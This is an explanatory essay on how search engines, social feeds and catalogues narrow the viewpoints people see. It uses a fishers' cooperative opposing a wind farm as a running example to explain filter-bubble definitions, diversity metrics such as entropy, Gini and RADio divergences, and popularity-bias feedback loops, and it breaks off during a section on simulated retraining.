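# How recommenders and search engines narrow the range of views people see, and how to measure and widen it

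## How ranking and filtering decide what people see

Search engines, social media feeds, news apps and library catalogues hold far more than anyone can read, so each shows each person a short list. A search engine builds its list in response to a query, the words someone types. A recommender system builds its list from data about that person and other people, without needing a query. Critics have worried since at least 2001 that this selection narrows the range of perspectives people see. A perspective here means a position on a contested question, or the group standpoint from which someone writes.

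Some selection has to happen. Instagram reported that by 2016, before it introduced algorithmic ranking, its users were missing 70% of the posts in their feeds. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan cites that figure in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), and adds that newest-first order is also an algorithm, though a simple one, and is no more neutral than the rest. Accounts with a large audience gain more audience under newest-first order too. Selection also existed before software. In *Being Digital* (1995), excerpted in Elon University's collection of early internet predictions, MIT Media Lab founder Nicholas Negroponte described the older mass media as "successive layers of filtering". Since every system leaves out most of what is available, research needs to establish which things a system leaves out and what to compare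 it with.

### One article, six stages

Suppose a cooperative of small-boat fishers publishes an article on its website opposing a planned offshore wind farm, and also posts the text on X. Hardly anyone else writes from that standpoint. To reach a reader, the article has to get through six stages: inclusion in the collection, moderation, retrieval, scoring, re-ranking and display. Real systems merge or reorder some of these stages, but *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) describes much the same sequence for recommenders in general.

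Inclusion is easy to overlook because people don't see what was left out. There is no register of all web pages, so Google's crawler, the program that fetches pages, finds new ones by following links from pages it already knows or by reading lists that site owners submit. In *How Search Works*, Google promises nothing beyond that. The crawler skips some pages, including those behind a login. Google may also leave a fetched page out of its index (the database it searches), and when several pages have similar text, it picks one to represent the group. A fishers' cooperative whose site nobody links to can therefore be left out even if nobody at Google has an opinion about fishers. On X, the post is included at once because anybody can post. A newspaper's own recommender would never include it, because its pool holds only what the newspaper produces. Stray and colleagues call a pool like X's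 "open" and one like the newspaper's "closed". They call a pool "curated" if an operator fills it from outside publishers, as a music service does.

Moderation removes items that break the platform's rules or demotes them, leaving them up but showing them to fewer people. Even if the rules cover only spam or violence, moderation can make a perspective less visible if the people who hold it write in ways that the software flags more often. Small penalties can also have large effects. Narayanan simulated a post spreading through a network and then lowered the chance that a user would see it. A 10% reduction barely changed the post's reach, but a 20% reduction cut it tenfold. The exact figures come from a toy model, but they are a reason to examine demotion as well as removal, particularly as authors can rarely tell when their posts have been demoted. When Google receives many valid copyright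 complaints about a site, it may even demote that site's other pages.

Retrieval, the step that picks candidate posts, makes the biggest cut. In 2023 Twitter (now X) picked about 1,500 candidates for each request from a pool of hundreds of millions of posts. If the pool held one day's posts, roughly 500 million, that is three in a million. The version of the code that X (2026) released in May draws candidates from two sources. One supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows. The other searches the rest of the platform by similarity. A neural network turns the user's history of likes, replies and shares into a list of numbers, and another turns each post into a list of the same length. The system then multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products and keeps the posts with the highest totals.

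For a reader who follows no fishers and has only ever liked posts in favour of wind power, the cooperative's post may get a low total. In that case it never becomes a candidate, and no later stage can bring it back. It may also get a high total, since the post is about wind farms and the numbers might capture topic better than stance. The outcome can't be predicted from the design alone. Either way, anyone who adds variety only at the end of the process is rearranging a set that an earlier stage chose largely by its connection to the user's past activity.

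Scoring puts the surviving candidates in order. X estimates fifteen probabilities for each post, including that the user will like it, reply to it, linger on it, mute its author or report it. It then combines them into a single score, which the negative reactions lower. Ordering items by predictions like these is called engagement-based ranking. Our fishers' post could rank low because readers find it dull, or because supporters of wind power often mute such accounts. In the second case, the post would rank low in those supporters' feeds even though its content would be new to them.

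X's model also scores each candidate independently of the others, which keeps the scores consistent and lets the company store them for reuse. At this stage, a post praising the wind farm gets the same score whether it is the first such post or the tenth. Any correction has to come from re-ranking, a second pass that adjusts the ordered list. X lowers the scores of further posts by the same author, and Google generally shows no more than two pages from one site among its top results. Neither rule depends on viewpoint, so posts by ten authors or pages from ten sites can all express the same view.

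Companies also insert material while they assemble the feed. Most of it is advertising, but not all. In a paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Laura Edelson, Frances Haugen and Damon McCoy cite leaked TikTok documents on "heating", in which staff push chosen videos into feeds until the videos reach a set number of views.

People pay more attention to items near the top of the screen, so an item ranked fortieth may be in the feed and still reach almost nobody. Default settings also affect what people see. X opens on its For You feed, and users who want only posts from accounts they follow have to switch by hand, as the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI notes in *Code of X's Algorithm Published*. Whatever people then click, watch or skip becomes data for the next round of ranking.

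### How the software estimates what suits whom

Retrieval and scoring both depend on guessing what is relevant. Most systems combine several methods of guessing, and each can leave out a perspective in a different way.

Content-based filtering compares items by their content, such as their words, their language, or a video's title and description. Someone who reads about fishing quotas gets the cooperative's article because it shares terms with that earlier reading. The method works even for a new item that has no audience yet. Its drawback is that it keeps offering people items similar to those they have already seen.

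Collaborative filtering can ignore the content and look only at who chose what. Amazon used it in the late 1990s to tell customers what other buyers of the same product had bought. A more powerful version, matrix factorisation, came out of a contest that Netflix opened in 2006 with 100 million film ratings from half a million users. The ratings form a table with a row for each user and a column for each film, nearly all of it blank. The program estimates how much each user likes each of a set of hidden traits, and how much of each trait each film has. To predict a rating, it multiplies the user's liking for each trait by the amount in the film and adds up the results. It adjusts its estimates until the predictions come close to the known ratings, then uses the same calculation to fill in the blanks.

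In Narayanan's worked example, the hidden traits are "funny" and "informative", though the program doesn't label them that way. It can find film genres without anyone labelling a film. By the same logic, it could detect a political divide from unlabelled articles if readers' choices split along it. It cannot place an item that nobody has chosen yet, and it has little data on views that few people hold.

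Web search also ranks pages by the links between them. Google launched with PageRank and still counts a much-altered form of it among its core ranking systems. In the original version, each page divides its score equally among the pages it links to, and the program repeats this until the scores settle. A link from a much-linked page therefore raises a page's score more than a link from an obscure one. The score is the same for every searcher, so if the wind company's press office outranks the fishers because higher-scoring sites link to it, personalisation (fitting results to the individual) is not the cause.

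Most social media feeds are built around engagement prediction, which uses data on how similar users responded to similar posts. The company chooses which responses count. YouTube used clicks until 2012, but this led to a flood of clickbait thumbnails, so it switched to expected watch time. TikTok gives weight to whether people watch a video to the end. The predictions are surprisingly poor for any one person. By Narayanan's account, users on most platforms engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, and on TikTok with a little over 5%. The predictions work better in aggregate, at finding posts that will do well with a crowd or a niche. One person's feed therefore does not reliably show that person's opinions, or even what the software has inferred about them.

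### Where search engines, feeds and catalogues differ

Search results depend heavily on the query. Stray and colleagues note that they tend to be much less personalised than recommendations, so two people who type the same words will often see similar pages. But a search for the benefits of offshore wind and a search for the harm it does to fishing retrieve different pages before any ranking begins. An AI answer engine narrows the range further, because it writes one answer from a few retrieved sources and users can't find the rest on a later page of results.

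A feed doesn't have to answer a query, so the platform has almost complete control over what it shows. Edelson (2025), in *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them*, lists some of the settings on which feeds differ, including how much unfamiliar material they introduce and how narrowly they target individual interests. Two feeds that both maximise engagement can therefore differ a good deal in the variety they offer.

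In a library, people do most of the filtering before any software runs. Librarians decide what to buy or license, and cataloguers describe each item in a record with a title, an author and subject headings. A basic catalogue search matches the reader's words against that record, not the full text. If the fishers had printed a pamphlet, every reader would miss it if the library never acquired it or if it was catalogued under a heading that nobody thinks to type.

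### The Daily Me and three different complaints

In 1995, Negroponte wrote about personalised news as something to look forward to. He imagined software that would scan every newswire and newspaper, monitor every broadcast, and compile a paper "printed in an edition of one", which became known as the Daily Me. He did not think people would want it all the time. He also described a "Daily Us", the shared paper with its crossword and humour column, and suggested a knob for turning personalisation up or down.

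In *Republic.com* (2001), the law professor Cass Sunstein warned against the Daily Me. He argued that democracy depends on shared experiences and on people meeting topics and ideas they would not have chosen in advance. Newspapers and broadcasters had provided both, more or less as a by-product, and he expected society to fragment as their role shrank.

In Sunstein's account, readers do the filtering themselves. *The Filter Bubble* (2011), by the internet activist Eli Pariser, shifted attention to software that filters for them, based on inferences they never see. Strictly, a filter bubble is a narrowing caused by the system's personalisation. An echo chamber is a group whose members hear mostly their own views from one another, and it can form without an algorithm. Pariser's best-known evidence came from two friends who searched Google for "Egypt" during the 2011 revolution. One got prominent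 links about the uprising, and the other got none on the first page. For *Slate*, the journalist Jacob Weisberg then had five people of differing politics run the same searches and found only minor differences. Both tests were too small to settle much either way.

People now use "filter bubble" for at least three complaints that are worth keeping separate. The first is that each user sees only views they already hold. The second is that systems push everyone towards the same popular items; Narayanan cites a finding that the top 1% of authors on Twitter received 80% of tweet views. The third is that ranking favours hostile items, because posts that start quarrels attract comments and the system counts comments as success.

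These complaints partly contradict one another. If everybody sees the same popular items, nobody is isolated in a bubble. A supporter of wind power might often see fishers' views, but only in posts by the angriest fisher. That would suggest a problem with hostility, but it wouldn't be evidence of a bubble. A study showing that a system doesn't have one of these problems therefore doesn't rule out the others. A remedy can also trade one problem for another. For example, adding the other side's most popular posts to people's feeds can expose them to more hostility if those posts are also the most insulting.

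Anyone judging a particular system should therefore start by defining "narrower" and choosing how to measure it and which baseline to compare it with, such as a chronological feed or the whole catalogue. They can then test whether popular items crowd out the rest and whether engagement ranking places divisive ones higher. The next step, separating the system's effect from what people would have picked anyway, is harder. Finding out whether a changed feed changes anyone's opinions takes experiments on people. Web search, AI answers and library catalogues need their own checks, since their results depend more on the query and the collection. Evaluators should choose a remedy last, because the choice depends on the stage at which the perspective was lost. The options include re-ranking for variety, ranking by agreement across groups, better user controls and a legal duty.

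## Defining and measuring a narrower range of views

A claim that a news app narrows its readers' range of views could be about the articles the app shows, the articles people click, or the opinions they end up holding. It could be about each reader or all of them together. "Range" might mean topics, newspapers, parties or arguments, and "narrower" needs a baseline. Researchers who make these choices differently can study the same app and correctly reach opposite conclusions.

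### Three things called a filter bubble

Researchers have for years used the name "filter bubble" for different things. *Are We Studying the Same Filter Bubble?* (Albert, Leysen and colleagues, 2026) found 116 relevant empirical papers and coded 40 of them, ten at a time, until further papers added nothing new to the coding scheme. These studies looked for the bubble in three different places.

Some studies look at what the system puts out, which the group call the algorithmic exposure bubble. Their example is their own earlier study, which measured how varied the topics and politics were in two news websites' recommendations. Other studies look at which recommendations people click, finish or come back to, which the group call the user-behaviour-narrowing bubble. The remaining studies look for a change in what people want, which the group call the preference-reinforcement bubble. One of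 these compared four ranking algorithms by how users' preferences changed over repeated rounds.

One of the three can easily narrow without the others. A supporter of wind power might get the fishers' article in her feed every day and scroll past it, so her reading is narrow even though her exposure is varied. Or the feed might drop the fishers for a month without changing her mind, since she already knew their case. A study that finds varied exposure therefore can't refute a claim about preferences. Some studies measure more than one of the three, which helps.

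The 40 papers can't show how common each kind is, because Albert and colleagues picked them for variety rather than representativeness. They also searched only for the phrase "filter bubble", so they will have missed work that uses other names for the same problem.

The preference-reinforcement bubble is also the kind that people most easily confuse with an echo chamber. Views may harden in both, but the main cause is the recommender in the bubble and users' own choices in the echo chamber. Researchers therefore can't distinguish the two by recording only that views harden.

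### How the method shapes the finding

*A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (Hartmann, Wang and colleagues, 2024) covers 129 studies of social media. It counts 69 studies that support the existence of echo chambers, 34 with mixed results and 25 with little or no support. These totals mix the two ideas because the review uses "echo chamber" for both.

The results depend on the methods, so the 69 to 25 split should not be read as a vote. Researchers who define an echo chamber as like-minded people clustering together, and who analyse networks of follows, likes and retweets, usually find one. Those who survey people about everything they read and watch usually find little evidence of one.

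Both methods have errors that favour their usual findings, which are narrow exposure for network studies and varied exposure for surveys. Network data typically covers one platform, and the most active and partisan users produce most of it. Surveys also cover television and newspapers, but they rely on memory, and people tend to overstate how much they read from the other side. Some network studies also risk circular reasoning because they infer people's politics from their connections, then report that people connect with others who share their politics.

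The choice of data can change the result even within one platform and one group of people. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study of the Catalan parliament on Twitter that found separate camps in the network of relations between accounts, but not in the network of retweets. The reviewers also acknowledge a likely publication bias towards positive results. Given these problems, the tally can't settle whether echo chambers exist, and anyone who cites it should at least give the definition they are using.

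### One reader or all readers

If half of an app's readers get only articles in favour of a wind farm and the other half get only articles against it, each reader's range of views is as narrow as possible, although the app as a whole gives both sides equal space. If everyone instead gets the same ten balanced articles, each reader sees a wide range of views, but nobody sees the thousand other articles in the catalogue.

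Individual and collective diversity can therefore move in opposite directions. *What is Media Diversity and Do Recommender Systems Have It?* (Bengani, Stray and Thorburn, 2023) reports that when Spotify personalised its podcast recommendations, the variety in each user's listening fell by 11.5%, while the variety of podcasts streamed by all users together rose by almost 6%.

Other useful measures fall between these two levels. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) measures the breadth of one user's list, the overlap between different users' lists, the share of the catalogue that the system reaches, and how evenly the system spreads exposure over those items. Any of these can change over time, as the next section describes.

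### Putting a number on it

For example, a reader's feed might contain ten articles about a proposed wind farm. Seven support building it as planned, two support a smaller version, one opposes it because of the cost, and none takes the fishers' side. The reader's last ten clicks split 8, 1, 1, 0 across the same four viewpoints. In the whole catalogue, the split is 4, 3, 2, 1 for every ten articles.

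One common measure is entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of each viewpoint, and the sum runs over all viewpoints. Entropy is zero when every article takes the same view and highest when all views have equal shares. With four viewpoints the maximum is 2 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. For the feed, the sum is 0.7 × 0.51 + 0.2 × 2.32 + 0.1 × 3.32, or 1.16 bits. The missing viewpoint adds nothing. The maximum grows with the number of categories (eight viewpoints would allow 3 bits), so entropies from studies that sorted articles differently are not comparable.

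A second measure is average dissimilarity within the list, usually called intra-list diversity. The survey *Multi-Objective Recommendation in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) defines it as the average pairwise dissimilarity between the items:

ILD = (sum of d(i, j) over all pairs) ÷ (number of pairs)

The score depends on d, the rule for how different two items are. The simplest rule gives 1 to a pair with different viewpoints and 0 to a pair with the same one. The feed's ten articles make 45 pairs, of which 23 differ, so it scores 23/45, or 0.51.

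Economists use the Gini coefficient to measure inequality of income, and it works equally well for inequality of attention:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| ÷ (2n²x̄)

The x's are the counts for each viewpoint, n is the number of viewpoints and x̄ is the average count. Zero means every viewpoint appears equally often, so here a *higher* number means a narrower feed. The feed scores 44 ÷ 80, or 0.55.

In *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), the formula for an individual user covers only the items that user has consumed at least once. That suits the paper's aim of measuring how people spread repeat consumption over items. If the same rule were applied to viewpoints, it would drop the fishers from the calculation because their view is completely missing from the feed. The feed's score would then improve from 0.55 to 0.40, making the feed look more even.

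| | Split | Entropy (bits) | Average dissimilarity | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past clicks | 8, 1, 1, 0 | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| Feed | 7, 2, 1, 0 | 1.16 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Catalogue | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1.85 | 0.78 | 0.25 |

By all three measures, the feed is wider than what the reader has been choosing and narrower than what was available. The company can say that it shows people more variety than they pick for themselves, a critic can say that it hides much of the debate, and both would be right about the same ten articles. Bengani and colleagues found no consensus on what the baseline should be. A chronological feed would be a third possible baseline, showing the range the reader would get without the ranking. Evaluators should state which baseline they used in the same sentence as the result.

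### Measuring distance from a target

These measures share the weakness of ignoring which viewpoint gets the most articles. They reflect only how evenly the articles spread over the viewpoints, so if the feed had seven articles from the fishers and none in favour of building, every score in its row would stay the same.

Divergence measures fix this by comparing the feed's shares, Q, with a chosen set of shares, P. The classic one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P log₂(P ÷ Q). In our example it is infinite, because the fishers' share of the feed is zero and the formula divides by that share. Researchers can avoid this by mixing a tiny amount of P into Q.

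Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2024), in *RADio*, prefer the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both sets of shares with their average, M. They take the square root so that it behaves like a proper distance:

D = √( H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q) )

The distance runs from 0, for identical shares, to 1, for shares with nothing in common. If P is the catalogue, M, the average of the feed's and the catalogue's shares, is 0.55, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05, with an entropy of 1.60 bits. The feed's and the catalogue's own entropies average 1.50 bits. The distance is the square root of the difference, or 0.32. The feed's distance from the reader's past clicks is only 0.12.

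A single feed of ten articles is too small a sample to draw conclusions from. Ten articles drawn at random from that catalogue would typically differ from it by about 0.2. An evaluator needs many lists, and should calculate what random lists would score before interpreting the result.

RADio also accounts for position, so the same ten articles can pass or fail depending on their order. An article's weight is 1 divided by its rank, so the first counts ten times as much as the tenth. If the seven articles in favour of building come first, they hold 89% of the weight, and the feed's entropy drops from 1.16 to 0.61 bits. That is below the 0.92 bits of the past clicks (if those all count equally), so the feed now looks narrower than the reader's own choices. If the other three articles come first instead, they hold 63% of the weight.

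The RADio framework uses this one formula for five measures, by changing what goes into P and Q:

- Calibration compares the topics and reading difficulty of the recommendations with the reader's history.
- Fragmentation compares the news events shown to one reader with those shown to another.
- Activation compares how emotional the recommended articles are with how emotional the available ones are.
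- Representation compares viewpoints in the recommendations with viewpoints in the available articles.
- Alternative Voices does the same for people from minority and majority groups.

Vrijenhoek (2025), in *RADio-*, has since published simplified code for anyone who wants to run them.

### Theories of democracy as targets

A low divergence means that the feed is close to the target, which is desirable only if the target is. *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025), which uses RADio, also notes that the scores are not good or bad in themselves. Someone therefore has to decide what the shares should be, which is a political question.

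*Recommenders with a mission* (Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues, 2020) uses four theories of democracy to define what a recommender should show, following earlier work by the legal scholar Natali Helberger. In the liberal theory, citizens know best what they need, so the recommender should fit their tastes, including any taste for celebrity news and cat videos. In this theory, it matters little if readers hear about different events, as long as they all hear about the big issues around elections.

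In the participatory theory, citizens have a more active role in the community, so everyone should see the same main topics, though not necessarily the same articles, and viewpoints should appear in proportion to their weight in society. In the deliberative theory, people should weigh opposing arguments before they reach a conclusion, so each view should get equal space and the tone should be calm. Critical theorists object that calm, balanced debate tends to favour those who already have power. They would give the most space to the voices people hear least, even if those voices are angry.

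For the example feed, these theories lead to very different scores:

| Theory | Target for viewpoints | Target shares (%) | Feed's distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | The reader's own preferences | 80, 10, 10, 0 | 0.12 |
| Participatory | In proportion to prevalence | 40, 30, 20, 10 | 0.32 |
| Deliberative | Equal | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 0.48 |
| Critical | In inverse proportion to prevalence | 12, 16, 24, 48 | 0.65 |

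The liberal row is an approximation that uses past clicks, because RADio sets no viewpoint target for that theory. The participatory row has a bigger problem, because it uses the catalogue to stand for society. If a newspaper employs only writers who like wind farms, its recommender can match the catalogue perfectly, score 0, and never show a reader any objection. RADio acknowledges that its measures can't detect a catalogue that is already skewed, and suggests taking the target from outside the catalogue, for instance from competitors' output or the parties' shares in government.

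High scores are just as easy to misread. *D-RDW* (2025), a news recommender built for variety, aimed for a large divergence from its dataset because the dataset did not mention the parties equally. But a feed can be far from a lopsided catalogue without being balanced. In the wind farm example, a feed with all ten articles in favour of building would be 0.63 away from the catalogue, twice as far as the actual feed, yet it would show only one view. In 2020, Vrijenhoek and colleagues had already rejected simply maximising the divergence. They changed the target to the shares they wanted and still treated a smaller divergence as better, which seems much safer.

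They also leave the choice of theory to each media organisation. This is reasonable for a newspaper with a stated mission, but less reassuring for a company under scrutiny. Most current recommenders already lean towards the liberal model, whether or not anyone intended it, so a company that picks the liberal target after the fact is likely to pass. An outside evaluator can address this by reporting the distance from several targets, as in the table, and arguing separately about which one matters.

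The definition behind each measure's name also needs checking, because the same name can refer to different measures. Alternative Voices concerns people from minority groups in the original framework, but in *Democratizing News Recommenders* it concerns how far an article's framing departs from the user's history. A good score on one is not evidence of a good score on the other.

### When the source stands in for the viewpoint

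All of these calculations assume that somebody has correctly identified the viewpoint of every article. This is the hardest part, and most studies take a shortcut.

The simplest shortcut is to label each newspaper or website and give all its articles the same label. A common US score runs from −1, for a site that only Democrats share, to 1, for a site that only Republicans share. However, an outlet's label is a poor guide to any one article. In *Journalist Ideology and the Production of News*, Boxell, Conway and Longuet-Marx (2026) scored the political slant of more than 9 million articles published by almost 300 US newspapers between 2013 and 2018, and followed journalists who changed employers. The outlet explained 20% of the variation in slant between articles, the journalist explained 8%, and the tendency of journalists to work at outlets that suit them explained another 7%. Some of the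 remaining variation will be noise in the scoring, so the true figure for outlets may be higher.

Classifying stories by their source can also hide segregation completely. *Curation Bubbles* (Green, McCabe and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a left-leaning, a neutral and a right-leaning source. One person picks stories that suit the left from all three sources and shares them with left-leaning followers, while another does the same for the right. The two audiences see many of the same sources but none of the same stories. The neutral source looks moderate only because each side shares a different half of its stories. The researchers found evidence of this pattern in sharing by 1.6 million Twitter accounts linked to US voter records, and in both sharing and exposure on Facebook. A study that labels sources rather than stories may therefore report more mixing than there is, particularly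 for outlets near the middle.

Another problem with scores based on sharing is that people sometimes share an article to denounce it, as *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (2022) acknowledges about the scores it uses. Such scores also measure something slightly different from a judgement of the outlet itself. In *DomainDemo* (2025), a dataset of link-sharing on Twitter, audience-based scores agreed well with other audience-based scores but less well with ratings of the sources.

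Averaging also hides how much a person's news sources vary. The Google Search study gave each person the average score of the news sites they visited. Someone who reads only centrist news gets a score near zero, and so does someone who splits their time between the far left and the far right.

### Scales made for two parties

A left-right scale works tolerably well in a country with two big parties. In Hartmann and colleagues' review, 54 studies covered the United States and 10 covered Italy, the next most studied country. Studies from the US and the UK supported the echo chamber idea more often than studies from Germany, France or the Netherlands. The reviewers suspect that echo chambers form online where society is already split into two camps. If so, the American results may not apply elsewhere.

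The scale is also ambiguous in a country with six parties, where a score in the middle could mean a centrist party or a mix of voters from both ends. Views on the wind farm don't fit the scale well even in a two-party country, because a conservative landowner and a left-wing bird charity might both oppose it.

When views are sorted by party or by position, the divergence formulas treat every pair of categories as equally far apart. Replacing one left-wing party with a similar one therefore changes the score as much as replacing it with a far-right party. The RADio paper lists this as a limitation. Average dissimilarity can account for these differences, but someone has to decide how far apart the parties are.

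### Errors by automatic labellers

Researchers use software to label articles because nobody can read a million of them. To test RADio on articles from Microsoft's news site, the team used software to find the politicians and parties that each article names. This doesn't show whether an article agrees with the people it names. The fishers' article would presumably name the minister who approved the wind farm, so it would count as a mention of her party. To measure minority voices, the software counted the people named in an article who had no Wikipedia page, a method the team calls largely oversimplified.

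The software's labels could not be checked against correct ones, so its error rate is unknown. Measures with simple inputs, such as topic, showed clear differences between recommenders, but measures with complicated inputs did not. The recommenders could really be alike in those respects, or bad labels could equally have blurred the differences.

Boxell and colleagues did better on this point. They trained a language model on articles that politicians had tweeted, and it compared well with human coders. But the model predicts the party of the politician who would share an article, which is not quite the same as identifying what the article argues.

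Random errors make a narrow feed look wider. Suppose every article in a feed takes the same view, and the labeller gets one in ten wrong, spreading its errors evenly across the three other viewpoints. Over many articles, the feed's entropy is measured as 0.63 bits instead of zero. Systematic errors are worse. If the labeller files the fishers' articles under "opposed because of cost", their viewpoint disappears from both the feed and the catalogue, and no formula will reveal the loss. The remedy is to have people label a sample by hand, with extra articles from the rarest viewpoints, and to report the error rate for each viewpoint.

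### Many topics, one view

A feed can cover ten topics equally and show only one party's position on each. Its topic entropy would be the highest possible, but its viewpoint entropy would be zero. This is a serious problem in practice because topic labels are easy to get, and many systems report variety of topic or wording as if it were variety of opinion.

Measures based on wording can be even less informative. RADio reports average dissimilarity, computed from the words in each article, for four neural-network recommenders, with scores from 0.984 to 0.990. Any two news articles share few distinctive words, so nearly every list looks diverse and the measure hardly distinguishes the systems.

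The size of the categories also affects the result. When the same team compared recommendations with readers' histories, the average distance was around 0.6 using broad categories such as "sports" and around 0.8 using subcategories such as "baseball", for the same recommendations. *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles* (2025) cites a similar finding, that filter bubbles look stronger when items are classified more finely. Someone could therefore make a bubble easier or harder to find just by choosing the categories.

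Some researchers now label an article's frame, the angle from which it presents an issue, such as economics or morality. *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (2025) takes this approach. Frames capture viewpoints better than topics do, but two articles can both treat a wind farm as an economic question and reach opposite conclusions. For a contested question, the most dependable unit is the position an article takes and the reason it gives. This requires a new set of labels for each dispute, which takes a lot of work and probably explains why so few studies do it.

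## Testing whether popular items crowd out the rest

Popularity bias is a system's tendency to show already popular items more than users' tastes warrant. It is hard to test for because users' tastes also make some items more popular than others. If most readers of a news app prefer the wind company's article to the fishers' article, the company's article should get more readers. An evaluator therefore has to find out how much of an item's lead comes from users' tastes and how much comes from the system showing it more because it was already popular.

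### How a small lead grows

Suppose the two articles are equally appealing, so that one in ten people who notice either headline will click on it. The fishers' article can still fall behind, and the problem usually starts with a lack of data. Fleder and Hosanagar (2009), in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, point out that collaborative filtering can't recommend an item with little history, even to people who would like it. The little data there is can also mislead. If ten people notice the fishers' headline, there is a 35% chance that none of them clicks, and software that ranks articles by their observed click rate will then put it last.

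Position distorts the data further. Suppose 1,000 people open the app, all of them notice the company's article at the top, and about 100 click on it. Only 100 people scroll down to the fishers' article in twentieth place, and about 10 of them click. Each headline drew clicks from about 10% of the people who noticed it. But software that divides clicks by the number of people who opened the app will estimate a click rate of about 10% for the company's article and 1% for the fishers' article.

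When the developers retrain the model on these clicks, it ranks the fishers' article even lower, fewer people see it, and the next batch of data contains even fewer clicks for it. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes this as a feedback loop in which exposure shapes behaviour, behaviour shapes the training data, and the data shapes the next round of exposure. The early lead can come from anything, including a hostile tone that attracts comments.

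### The urn example

A simple model, which mathematicians usually describe with coloured balls in an urn, shows how luck can make one of two equally good items more popular. Each item starts with one click, and its chance of getting each new click equals its share of past clicks. The first new click is equally likely to go to either item, but the item that gets it then has two of the three clicks and so a two-thirds chance of getting the next.

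After ten new clicks, every split from 10–0 to 0–10 is equally likely. If a fair coin decided each click, 5–5 would be 252 times as likely as 10–0. In the long run, the first item's share settles at some value between 0 and 1, and all values are equally likely. One item therefore ends up with over 80% of the clicks in 40% of runs (20% for each item), even though the two are equally good. The same mechanism could affect book loans and citations.

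The outcome is more extreme if the leader gets more than its proportional share of new clicks. Suppose an item's chance of getting the next click is proportional to its past clicks raised to a power p. *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback* (Oliveira, 2018) describes three cases: if p is below 1, the shares even out; if p is exactly 1, they settle at a random value, as above; and if p is above 1, one item eventually gets every new click. With p = 2, the item that gets the first click has odds of 4 to 1 for the next, then 9 to 1, then 16 to 1 if it keeps winning. In 54% of runs, it gets every later click.

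Ranked lists probably resemble this last case, because an item that leads by a single click can take the top position and get far more attention. For p above 1, Oliveira also proved that once two items have many clicks in total, an item with 52% of them will almost certainly never drop to 51%. But a clear leader can take a long time to emerge, so a short study might not detect a problem.

Fleder and Hosanagar's version of the urn adds people's own preferences. Without a recommender, 70% of people would choose item A and 30% item B. The recommender always suggests whichever item is ahead, and people follow its suggestion half the time. In 73% of runs, A ends up with 85% of the market. In the other 27%, B gets ahead early and A, although most people prefer it, ends up with 35%. Sales data from either kind of run would misrepresent what people wanted.

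### The Music Lab experiment

Normally, nobody can check whether a hit would become a hit again if its market started over, because each market develops only once. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, addressed this by running several copies of the same market in parallel. Their website, Music Lab, let visitors play, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. In each of two experiments, about 1,400 people chose songs without any information about other people's choices. The researchers randomly assigned the rest to eight "worlds" of about 700 people each, where participants could see how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song.

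In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the group that chose independently. A song's market share also differed more between two worlds than between two halves of the independent group. The best songs, judged by the independent group's downloads, rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but Salganik and colleagues found that almost any other result was possible.

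The first experiment showed the songs in random order, and the second sorted them by downloads in the eight worlds. Inequality and unpredictability were higher in the second. This fits the idea that ranking by popularity strengthens the effect, but participants in the sorted worlds also saw the download counts, so the experiment can't separate the effect of position from the effect of knowing what others liked. The participants also differed somewhat between the two experiments (36% were female in the first and 74% in the second), though the researchers doubt that this mattered much.

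A follow-up, *Leading the Herd Astray*, tested whether false popularity could become real. In a similar market with 12,207 participants, the researchers displayed the songs' popularity in reverse. Most songs that falsely appeared popular or unpopular became so over time, but the reversal didn't hold for the market as a whole.

Music Lab had no personalised recommendations, and its participants, mostly teenagers and young adults, had little reason to care which song they picked. People may hold their views on a wind farm more firmly. Still, Music Lab is the best evidence here that popularity can lead to more popularity among real people, because random assignment rules out differences in taste between the worlds.

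### More variety for each person, less for everyone

Suppose ten people each read a different article. A recommender then suggests the same popular article to all of them, and they read that too. Each person's reading is now more varied, because they have read two articles instead of one. But reading across the whole group is more concentrated, because the popular article accounts for half of it.

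Fleder and Hosanagar found the same pattern in a simulation with 50 shoppers and 50 products. Shoppers preferred products close to their own tastes but knew about only some of the products. A recommendation made a shopper aware of a product and temporarily more likely to buy it. The researchers compared 200 rounds of shopping without recommendations to 200 rounds with them, and repeated this 1,000 times. A higher Gini coefficient means that sales are concentrated in fewer products.

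| | Gini of sales | Different products bought per person |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | 0.72 | 1.67 |
| Basic collaborative filter | 0.81 | 1.47 |
| Filter that discounts popular products | 0.74 | 1.83 |

The basic filter reduced variety at both levels. The second filter gave less weight to products that were popular with everyone, so each person bought a wider range. Sales still became slightly more concentrated on average, and did so in 83% of runs. Shoppers were discovering products that were new to them but already bought by other people. This may explain why people can sincerely report that a recommender introduces them to new things while small producers complain that it makes their products harder to find.

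When the simulated shop showed everyone a list of the five best-sellers, the Gini coefficient rose to 0.85, higher than with either filter. A recommender that replaces a best-seller list could therefore spread sales more widely, even if it concentrates them compared with no suggestions.

The conflict can also run the other way, as it did with Spotify's podcasts, so an evaluator has to measure both levels.

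### What two years of retraining does

In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Gabriele Barlacchi and colleagues simulated two years of monthly retraining, whereas most studies compare people with and without recommendations at a single point in time. They used real records of 1,021 Amazon customers buying 1,448 items (apparently types of product, such as coffee) and 366 users of the music service Last.fm listening to 9,254 artists.

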